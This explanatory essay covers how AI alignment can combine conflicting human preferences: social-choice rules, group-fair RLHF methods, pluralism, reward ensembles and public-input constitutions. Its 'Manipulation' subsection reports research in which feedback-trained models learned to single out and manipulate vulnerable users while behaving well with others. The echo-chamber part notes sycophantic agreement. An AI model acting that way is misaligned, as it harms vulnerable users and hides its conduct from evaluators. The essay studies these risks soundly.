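| Product | Each person's gains with that person's own baseline | Multiplying each person's gains by a different positive number |

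Harsanyi explained that adding up utilities requires only that we can compare differences in utility between people, while the worst-off rule requires only that we can compare levels. We can't establish either kind of comparability from people's choices between replies. With the fitted utilities, C is the only reply that gives all three people more than zero, so the worst-off rule picks it. Adding 1 to all of Chloe's utilities doesn't change her predicted choices or the ranking of the sums, but the lowest utility is then 0.9 for A and 0.7 for C, so the worst-off rule picks A.

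Rawls later avoided comparing utilities by defining the worst off as those with the fewest *primary goods*, such as income and opportunities. A developer could similarly define the worst-off users as those who get the least accurate answers, since accuracy is easier to check than satisfaction. But that measure would leave out what Chloe says she wants.

The product rule doesn't require comparing units between people, since multiplying Chloe's gains by six multiplies every product by six. The difficulty is choosing the baseline. If the baseline is each person's least favourite of A, B and C, then A and B both have a product of zero and C wins. If it is the hostile reply D, A wins by 18 to about 16.3. Giving no reply might be a natural baseline for an assistant, but the data would then have to show how each person compares every reply with silence.

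### The utility monster and the costly minority

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining *utility monsters*, beings who gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Maximizing total utility would let a monster take everything. Suppose 1,000 people with Ana's weights share the assistant with Chloe, whose weight on warmth is 2,400. The sums are then 1,000 for A, 2,400 for B and 2,380 for C. B has the largest sum, so everyone gets B, even though it is useless to the 1,000 people with Ana's weights.

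A utilitarian can accept this if Chloe would really gain that much, and say that it seems wrong only because we can't imagine such a gain. That defence fails if the 2,400 was estimated by fitting a model to her choices, because a person with modest preferences and almost no noise in their choices would get the same number. If everyone's utilities are scaled to the same range, A has a sum of 1,000 and B a sum of 1, so the utility monster no longer determines the result. But with the same scaling, someone whose need was real would also be overruled.

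Maximizing total utility can also justify harming one person to give many others small gains. If a cruel joke raises the utility of 10,000 readers by 0.01 each and lowers its target's by 50, total utility rises by 50. The worst-off rule would reject the joke if its target would then be the worst off.

The opposite problem arises when helping a minority makes everyone else much worse off. Suppose Chloe has weights of (0, 1) and the only alternative to A is a nearly worthless reply E that scores 0.01 on both features. A gives 1,000 people a utility of 1 and Chloe 0. E gives all 1,001 people 0.01. The worst-off rule picks E, so 1,000 people lose almost everything to give Chloe a benefit she would barely notice. The sum picks A by 1,000 to about 10.

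With a baseline of zero, the product rule also picks E, because Chloe's zero makes the whole product for A zero. But if A had a warmth of 0.001, its product would be 0.001, while E's would be 0.01 multiplied by itself 1,001 times, which is far smaller. The product rule therefore gives Chloe a veto when she gains nothing, but almost no protection when she gains slightly more. In less extreme cases it is a reasonable compromise, since doubling one person's gain exactly offsets halving another's.

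Harsanyi and Rawls both asked what people would choose if they didn't know whose place they would take. Harsanyi gave the chooser an equal chance of being anyone, so maximising expected utility means maximising average utility. Rawls thought the chooser would protect the worst-off position. In the choice between A and E, Rawls's rule means giving up a 1,000 in 1,001 chance of a good reply to avoid a tiny risk of a useless one. That caution is hard to justify for ordinary replies, but easier to justify when the worst outcome is a disaster.

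### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the worst-off rule to groups of annotators. The method first sorts annotators into groups by their choices and fits a reward model to each group. At each step of training, it finds the group whose reward model gives the assistant's current replies the lowest average score, then adjusts the assistant to raise that score.

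They also prove a lower bound on the gap between an assistant trained with a pooled reward model and the best assistant for a particular group. The bound rises as the group's share of the data shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive. They call this an impossibility result, but no single assistant, including one trained with MaxMin-RLHF, can be the best for two groups that want different things.

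In a small test, 80 percent of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20 percent favoured short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. A review can easily be both, so the majority didn't have to give up much in this test.

A larger test used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users. When the groups were equally large, a pooled reward model predicted the second group's choices 70.4 percent of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, this fell to 42 percent, which is worse than guessing. The researchers then trained assistants and had GPT-4 compare their replies with those of the original model. For one pair of groups, the trained assistants won this often:

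| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Pooled, first group ten times as large | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |

Chakraborty and colleagues learned the group reward models from equally large groups, so the first row is the fairest comparison. The second group still gained eight points, and the first lost nothing. On two other pairs of groups, the second group gained only two to three points, which could easily be chance because each test used only 50 prompts.

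Because the method uses the worst-off rule, it also needs utility levels that can be compared between groups. It compares the groups' average rewards directly, but each reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Adding a constant to one group's reward model would leave its predictions unchanged, yet could change which group counts as worst off and therefore which group the training tries to help. Developers could instead measure each group's gain over the original model, though they would still need a common unit.

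### A guarantee for every group

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) proposed comparing each group's result with the best that group could get from a single fixed mix of replies. A group that is hard to please then has a modest benchmark, so it can't make the outcome worse for everyone else the way Chloe does in the choice between A and E.

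An earlier method instead minimises the largest training loss of any group. It can concentrate on a group whose choices are hard to predict, while another group with a smaller loss remains far from its own best result.

The GLHF algorithm works with groups that the developers name in advance and that can overlap, such as older users and coffee experts. Training a separate assistant for each group would leave it unclear which one should answer an older coffee expert. Treating every combination of groups as its own group would turn ten groups into as many as 1,024, many with too little data.

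GLHF instead keeps one mix of replies and one influence score for each group. A user gets a reply from a blend of the mixes for all their groups. After each comparison, the algorithm updates only that user's groups. It shifts their mixes towards replies that win, and raises the influence of groups whose mixes would have done better than the blend.

With enough data, each group's distortion, measured against its own best fixed mix, is at most the bound Nash learning achieves for the whole population, which is about 2.5 when β is 5. One comparison per user is enough. The number of groups has little effect on how much data the algorithm needs, but a guarantee for a group that makes up 1 percent of users requires roughly 100 times as many comparisons in total as a guarantee for the whole population.

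With a factor of 2.5, a group may still get only 40 percent of its best possible result. Brodkey and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this in general if group membership gives no information about what people want. But the guarantee approaches the group's best possible result when nearly everyone in the group has the same favourite reply. Groups based on people's preferences are therefore much more useful than broad demographic ones.

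They tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, and on ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" that Claude Haiku 4.5 produced while playing 16 personas. They turned the ratings into simulated comparisons and measured the distortion for whichever group did worst:

| Ratings | GLHF | Nash learning for everyone | Choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffees | 1.08 | 1.28 | 1.12 |
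| Answers about the sky | 1.07 | 1.36 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, Nash learning raised average utility across the population but left several groups worse off than a random choice would have. GLHF avoided this, though its worst-off group did only slightly better than with a random coffee. The researchers chose the groups partly from a sample of the ratings, so groups that developers pick without such a sample might benefit less.

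Measuring each group against its own best outcome avoids comparing the size of one group's gains with another's. Within a group, however, GLHF's guarantee is still about average utility, and the coffee study treats one person's top rating as equal to another's. Because the guarantee is about an average, someone with unusual preferences in a large group can do badly even when it holds.

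## Serving different people without a single value function

Ana, Ben and Chloe only have to compromise if they all get the same reply. If each of them asks the assistant separately, it can send reply A to Ana and Ben, and reply B to Chloe. Everyone then gets their first choice, and nobody has to work out whether Chloe's 6 means more than Ana's 1.

Some researchers conclude that an AI system shouldn't aim for a single value function, because it would give each reply the same score for every reader. A function that takes both the reply and the reader as inputs avoids this, since it can score reply A highly for Ana and poorly for Chloe. But it doesn't settle what to do when a reply affects people other than the one who asked for it.

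### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three ways for an AI system to reflect disagreement:

| Kind of pluralism | What the assistant does | What the three readers get |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Gives all the reasonable answers | A, B and C together |
| Steerable | Adopts a particular perspective when directed to | A for Ana and Ben, B for Chloe |
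| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a target population would | A two thirds of the time and B one third, whoever asks |

*Overton pluralism* is named after the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable. It suits questions where the reader may want to consider several views, such as whether to hold a religious funeral. It makes replies longer, though, and someone has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include. An earlier system combined several models, each trained on a different community's views, and used another model to summarise their outputs. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to give several viewpoints.

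*Steerable pluralism* includes personalisation, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out, and also adapting a model to a culture or an organisation. Giving the right answers doesn't prove that a model has adopted the intended perspective. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested how closely models followed an organisation's way of making decisions and found that, in one domain, models with very different scores on this measure were about equally accurate. Such models could still reach different decisions on a new case.

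*Distributional pluralism* often serves individuals badly, even though it represents the population well. In the example, Ana and Ben would each get their favourite reply two thirds of the time and Chloe one third, an average of 56 percent. Always sending A would raise the average to 67 percent. Matching the population makes more sense for predicting survey answers or producing varied stories and images.

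### Personalisation and its limits

If a reply affects only the person who reads it, it makes sense to use that person's own weights, despite the earlier doubts about whether fitted weights capture what someone values. But many replies also affect other people. For example, Ana might ask the assistant to write a message to Chloe. Ana's weights favour a detailed, cold message that is worth nothing to Chloe, while a message based on Chloe's weights wouldn't sound like Ana. Ana might reasonably have the final say over her own message, but not if she wanted it to deceive or threaten Chloe.

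#### Echo chambers

An assistant that learns what a user likes to hear may also reinforce the user's existing opinions. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) found that people asked more one-sided questions when they searched with a conversational AI system than with an ordinary search engine. The bias grew when the system expressed opinions that matched their own. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that user profiles increase inappropriate agreement supports the same concern.

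These are effects on searches and replies, and effects on people's beliefs may be smaller. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues showed 23,377 Facebook users about a third less content from like-minded sources during the 2020 US election campaign, and found no measurable effect on political polarisation. A conversation with an assistant may influence people more than a feed does, and the experiment lasted only three months. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a personalised assistant will make its users more extreme.

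#### Privacy

Preference data can reveal things people never chose to disclose. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) studied the Facebook pages that more than 58,000 volunteers had liked. Given one gay man and one straight man, their model correctly identified which was which 88 percent of the time. For one Democrat and one Republican, the figure was 85 percent. Preference weights are a similar record, so a developer who stores Ana's weights may hold sensitive information about her even if every question she answered was about writing style. Keeping the weights on her own device, as Thonet and colleagues' method allows, reduces this risk.

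#### Manipulation

A system that adapts to each user can learn which users it can manipulate. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to earn approval from simulated users. The models learned to identify and manipulate vulnerable users even when these were only 2 percent of the total. They behaved well with everyone else, so a measure of average behaviour could easily miss the manipulation.

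Evidence is mixed on how much personal information helps an AI system persuade real people. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had details such as its opponent's age and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent would move towards its position were 81 percent higher than with a human debater. Without those details, it was not reliably more persuasive than a person. But Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), a study of nearly 77,000 people, that personalisation added little and that training and prompting a model to persuade mattered much more. The behaviour a developer rewards may therefore be a bigger danger than the system's knowledge of its users.

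#### Setting the limits

In *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues proposed three levels of control. Governments would set restrictions that nobody can change, companies would add their own rules, and users would adjust whatever remained. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, rules out using them to manipulate people or undermine their autonomy. People with different values still have to share limits like these, which apply to every user.

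They also share a default, because an assistant has to answer a new user before it knows anything about them, and many users never change the settings.

### Keeping several reward functions

Developers can train a small set of reward models that together represent the range of opinion, rather than one model for everyone or one for each person.

#### Matching the split on each pair

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for such a set of reward models, which it calls an *ensemble*. The models have weights that add up to 1. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of replies, the total weight of the models that score one reply higher equals the share of people who prefer that reply. The calibration error is the average squared difference between that weight and that share.

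Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe always choose the reply with the higher utility. An ensemble that puts two thirds of its weight on ranking the replies A, C, B and one third on B, C, A is perfectly calibrated. A single reward model with only the first ranking predicts a unanimous choice wherever people split two to one, which gives an error of (1/3)², or about 0.11.

The method doesn't need to know who gave each answer, so a calibrated ensemble can misrepresent the people behind the data. If half the population ranks three replies A, C, B and the other half ranks them B, C, A, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if the two halves ranked them A, B, C and C, B, A. An ensemble fitted to the first population could therefore consist of the second population's rankings. Half the people put B first, but no model in that ensemble would, and one model would put C first even though nobody does. Halpern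 and colleagues accept this limit and note that rankings of more than two replies would provide some of the missing information.

A good ensemble can be small. If we knew people's true rankings and drew k people at random, the expected squared error on a pair of replies would be p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share of people who prefer the first reply. This is at most 1/(4k), so with 25 people the squared error is at most 0.01, which means a typical gap of at most ten percentage points. But Halpern and colleagues prove that, unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble from the shares alone.

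They therefore use an approximate method that adds one reward model at a time, training each on the errors left by the previous ones. On four datasets, two to four reward models were enough to beat the lowest error that any single ranking could achieve, and the improvement levelled off at around six. However, this is a fairly easy test, because a single ranking predicts only 0 or 100 percent for each comparison, while an ordinary reward model can predict that two thirds of people prefer A to B.

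An ensemble might also include a reward model that reflects extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove such models at a limited loss of calibration, but the theorem gives little protection where people disagree most. They call a model extreme if it disagrees with a random annotator more than β times as often as the best possible model does, plus a margin. The theorem limits the total weight of extreme models to 1/(β − 1), which is no limit when β is 2 and one half when β is 3. In the most divided of the four datasets, the average majority was 63 percent, so even the best model would disagree with annotators 37 percent of the time. When β is 3, a model would have to disagree more than 111 percent of the time to count as extreme, so none could.

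Developers with an ensemble still have to decide how to use it. The assistant can show several models' replies or merge them, pick the model that suits the user, or pick a model at random according to the weights. These options correspond to the three kinds of pluralism. Halpern and colleagues also suggest that on some highly contested questions, a neutral answer or a refusal may be better than reflecting the population, and someone has to decide which questions those are.

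#### Matching the share of favourites

Standard RLHF and Nash learning can both produce a model that never gives the reply 49 percent of people prefer. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) aims for *population-proportional alignment*, in which the probability of each reply is at least a fixed fraction of the share of people who rank it first.

A random dictatorship would match those shares exactly, but pairwise comparisons don't reveal how many people rank each reply first. They do give an upper limit. If a third of people prefer B to A, then at most a third can have B as their favourite. The method finds each reply's lowest share of support against any other reply, then makes the chances proportional to those limits:

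| Reply | People who rank it first | Lowest support against another reply | Chance of being sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 67% | 67% | 50% |
| B | 33% | 33% | 25% |
| C | 0% | 33% | 25% |

A and B each get three quarters of their proportional share. C gets the rest, although it is nobody's favourite, because the comparisons can't rule out that a third of people rank it first. Kim and colleagues prove that with M replies, no method that uses only pairwise comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional share, which is 10 percent for 20 replies. If the list is short enough to show people, asking them for their favourite would remove the problem.

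Proportionality conflicts with majority rule. A method that always chooses the Condorcet winner gives no chance to a minority's favourite, so developers have to choose one or compromise between them. Kim and colleagues included a setting that controls this trade-off and tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. At the most proportional setting, the chosen film beat a randomly selected one 60 percent of the time, and every group got at least 49 percent of its proportional share. RLHF's choice beat a randomly selected film 78 percent of the time, but at least one group got none of its share.

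The results were weaker for a language model trained on comparisons that GPT-4.1 supplied. When groups preferred different styles, the worst-served group got 50 percent of its share, compared with 38 percent under a standard method that trains directly on comparisons. When groups wanted different levels of expertise, the figures were 14 and 13 percent.

The method also limits what a group can gain by answering falsely. A group with 10 percent of the population can never raise its favourite's chance above 55 percent. This limit is loose, but in the film test the average gain from false answers was under 0.1 percentage points at one moderate setting, compared with 6 points under RLHF.

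Proportional chances don't adapt to the person asking, so Chloe would get A half the time. They also give a harmful reply the same chance as a harmless one with equal support. If 1 percent of people most want an abusive reply, that reply has some chance of being chosen unless the developers remove it first.

#### A jury that changes over time

People's values can change after developers finish training a system. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, asks what would have happened if the researchers who founded the field of AI at Dartmouth in 1956 had built a widely used system with the values of their time. Its influence might have slowed later moral change.

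Freedman's proposed system first learns shared features and gives each person a set of weights on them, as in *LoRe*. A sample of these personal reward models then acts as a jury. The language model writes several answers, each juror ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Later, developers ask new people a few questions and use their responses to fit each person's weights on the existing features. This keeps the jury up to date without retraining the language model.

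Freedman tested the idea with simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Each had weights on six moral concerns, such as care, equality and respect for authority. Freedman chose the average weights by hand, so the test shows how the system works but provides no evidence about history. With 20 comparisons per person, the fitted weights ordered 86 to 91 percent of answer pairs correctly.

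The voting rule mattered more when the jurors disagreed more. In seven of nine cases, juries from a single century usually picked the same answer under all four voting rules. Juries that mixed the centuries did so on only one of three questions. On gender equality, the sixteenth-century jury's answer usually won under two rules that depend on first-place rankings, while the twentieth-century jury's answer usually won under the Borda count and a majority-based rule. The system therefore keeps people's values separate until the vote, but someone must still choose the voting rule, as with any other vote.

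Developers also have to decide how long jurors should serve. If people's values shift by at most δ a year and the jury includes everyone recruited over the last ω years, out-of-date jurors add at most

(ω − 1) × δ / 2

to the gap between the jury's values and the public's. With a shift of 0.02 a year and an 11-year window, this is 0.1, on a scale where opposite values are 2 apart. A shorter window keeps the jury more current but leaves fewer jurors, who may represent the public less accurately.

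This calculation only updates the weights on the original features, so it can't account for a new concern that none of them measures. The system also follows moral decline as readily as progress, since the same update that moves it from sixteenth-century values to ours would move it back if people's values reverted. Preventing that requires choosing some values in advance that updates can't change.

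### Asking people to agree on principles

People who want different replies may still agree on how an assistant should behave, so several projects have asked the public for principles or shared statements.

#### Early experiments

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a chatbot's *constitution*, a list of principles that a model uses during training to judge its own replies. Participants used a platform called Polis to vote on statements and add their own, producing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes.

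Polis groups people by how they vote and favours statements that every group supports. It scores each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. If 90 percent of each of two groups agree with a statement, it scores 0.81, while a statement with 100 percent support in one group and 50 percent in the other scores 0.5. Selecting statements by this score leaves out the most divisive issues, such as whether a chatbot should put the common good ahead of individual liberty.

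*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. It was a research model, and Anthropic didn't adopt all of the public's principles for its products, but it did add one from the project, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

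The *Habermas Machine*, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2024, helps small groups write a shared statement. Each participant gives an opinion on a question. A language model drafts possible statements, a reward model predicts how each participant would rank them, and a voting rule chooses one. Participants then criticise the statement, and the system revises it.

The experiments involved more than 5,000 people in the UK. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, although the mediators were not professionals. Group members' views also moved closer together, which didn't happen when people only exchanged opinions. The revised statements took account of minority criticisms, but support for the majority's position still grew. People may reach this kind of agreement because they understand others better or because they give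 way to them, and it's impossible to tell which from a rating of the final statement.

#### OpenAI's collective alignment work

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people from 19 countries judged replies to prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. Each participant ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time, and most of the larger disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

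The 80 percent figure is only a rough measure of support for the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences may have influenced the model's rankings, so some of the agreement may not come from the document. Participants also never saw the proposed rule changes, which researchers and AI models inferred from their answers.

OpenAI decided which changes to make. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Many participants also wanted the models to tailor political content to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Participants also supported allowing erotica for adults, but OpenAI postponed that decision.

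OpenAI had some good reasons to overrule participants, who judged each prompt in isolation and did not necessarily consider what would happen if millions of people used the same feature. But if the company can reject any proposal, the project is a form of consultation, and the public doesn't control the result.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up that used criteria the same participants had rated or written for each prompt. A rating of 10 meant a reply should definitely meet the criterion, and −10 meant it should definitely avoid meeting it. After cleaning, the dataset had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. The researchers released the full set and a shorter version with up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt.

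The short lists of criteria are easier to use but lose some of the disagreement. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted relevant Islamic context, and others wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The short list includes neither criterion, though it does include one about the effects on gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues say that the short lists often reflect the dominant views among participants.

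To score replies with the full set, the researchers multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, then add up the results for the criteria a reply meets. A criterion that 16 people rated counts twice as much as one with the same average rating that only its author rated. This is one value function for everyone, and it treats one person's rating of 10 as equal to another's. In a test with 982 people, participants preferred the reply with the higher score a little over 60 percent of the time. The scores matched the group's average ordering on about 75 percent of pairs, so they predict the group's view better than an individual's.

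In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, OpenAI still lists collective alignment among the ways it seeks public feedback.

#### Principles need interpretation

People can agree on a principle and disagree about what it requires. Ana and Chloe might both want the assistant to be respectful, but Ana may think that means giving her all the facts, while Chloe may think it means being gentle. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares a model that applies such principles to a judge. When rules and past cases support more than one decision, judges fall back on considerations such as justice or good policy, and people disagree about whose view of these should count. A list of principles therefore leaves part of the decision to whoever trains the model to interpret it.

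### The case for fair principles

The philosopher Iason Gabriel gave the best-known argument for a procedural approach in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept on reflection. Developers don't need to discover the true moral theory and build it into AI systems, he argued, because people disagree about which theory is true and imposing one on everyone would be a form of domination.

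Gabriel discussed three ways to look for them. One is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society, and another is to combine their views through voting or a similar process. The third draws on Rawls's idea of an *overlapping consensus*, from *Political Liberalism* (1993), in which people with different religious and moral beliefs support the same political principles, each for their own reasons. Gabriel's main example is human rights. A Christian might oppose torture because people are made in God's image, and a utilitarian because it causes suffering, but both can support a ban.

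Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus, in which people support a principle for moral reasons, from a truce that people accept only because they are too weak to win. They may break a truce once they become stronger, but moral support for a principle gives them a reason to keep it. An overlapping consensus therefore has an advantage over adding up preferences, because someone who loses a particular decision can still believe the system treated them fairly.

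However, principles that almost everyone accepts tend to be general, and fewer people may agree on more precise ones. For example, an assistant can't use a ban on torture to decide whether to write tailored political messages, or whether Chloe's wish for warmth should outweigh Ana's wish for detail.

A more basic objection is that no procedure is neutral. Polis counts participants equally and rewards agreement between groups. Someone who thinks religious authorities should settle moral questions rejects that procedure before anyone has voted. Rawls limited the consensus to "reasonable" views, roughly those that treat other people as free and equal, but critics of liberalism dispute that standard too. Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that a constitution is itself a way of aggregating people's views about principles. Voting on which procedure to use would require a procedure for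 that vote, and so on.

Defenders can reply that a procedure can be better than the alternatives without being neutral. A developer who avoids choosing a procedure will still release a system with some set of values, and a procedure at least gives people reasons and a chance to object. This argument is good when people can challenge the result and later change it, but weaker when a company chooses the participants, interprets their answers and can't be voted out by its users.

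### Who counts

Someone has to decide whose views to include before a procedure for combining them can start. Baum argues in *Social choice ethics in artificial intelligence* (2020) that designers can't leave this decision to the AI system, nor the decisions about how to measure people's views and how to combine them. If an AI system polled people on whose views should count, its choice of whom to poll would already assume an answer.

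The public-input projects show how practical limits can determine whose values are counted. Anthropic's participants were all Americans. OpenAI's had to be able to read English, though they could explain their views in their own language. Neither project covered everyone the systems affect, who include young children and people who never use AI but live with decisions others make with its help.

Animals can't vote or write principles, but their choices can reveal preferences. Researchers estimate how much hens value a perch or a nest by measuring how heavy a door they will push to reach it. These measurements show what matters most to a hen, but not how to compare its gains with a person's. If only people's answers count, animals matter only as much as people care about them. Suppose a farming plan raises the utility of three people by 1 each and lowers that of 100 hens by 0.1 each. The total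 change in utility is +3 if the hens don't count and −7 if they do.

Future people can't tell us their preferences. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that today's choices partly determine who will be born, so there is no fixed list of future people whose preferences we could try to predict. Some governments appoint a representative for future generations, such as the commissioner in Wales. Freedman's jury would eventually include future people, but only after earlier juries had made decisions that those people would have to live with.

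People who think that animals or future generations have moral claims can't accept a procedure as fair just because every current user agrees to it. Others may object that people who represent these groups will use the role to gain more influence for their own opinions. An overlapping consensus doesn't easily resolve this dispute, because the two sides disagree about who must be part of the consensus.

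### When one action has to serve everyone

Some actions can't be personalised. A charity can deliver each box of food to only one place, and a public building may have room for only one emergency notice. An AI system that makes such decisions has to balance people's interests somehow.

A single value function keeps these decisions consistent. Most of Ana, Ella and Finn prefer A to C, B to A, and C to B. If a system rewrote their shared notice whenever a majority preferred a different version, it would go from C to A to B and back to C, endlessly. A function that gives each version one score can't produce this cycle. It also makes the trade-offs explicit, so other people can inspect and challenge them.

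A supporter of a single function can also accept personalisation. Suppose each person's utility is the sum of what they get from their own reply and what they get from a shared action. The total for the group is then

sum over people of welfare weight × (utility of own reply + utility of shared action).

If each person's reply affects only them, the best choice is to send each person their favourite, whatever positive welfare weights we use. We therefore need to compare Chloe's 6 with Ana's 1 only when choosing the shared action.

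Critics can respond that consistent decisions don't require a function that covers every value. A system could keep its first decision unless there was a strong reason to reopen it, much as courts follow precedent. It could also refuse some actions whatever their benefits and decide the rest by vote or lottery. These methods still need rules that apply to everyone, but they don't have to put a number on each person's gains and losses.

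Either approach has to draw a line between private and shared matters, and where to draw it can be as controversial as the values themselves. Someone who asks for a political message tailored to a friend, for example, may see the request as private. When OpenAI refused to allow tailored political content, it treated the combined effect of many such requests as a shared matter, even though many of the people it consulted would have allowed the content.
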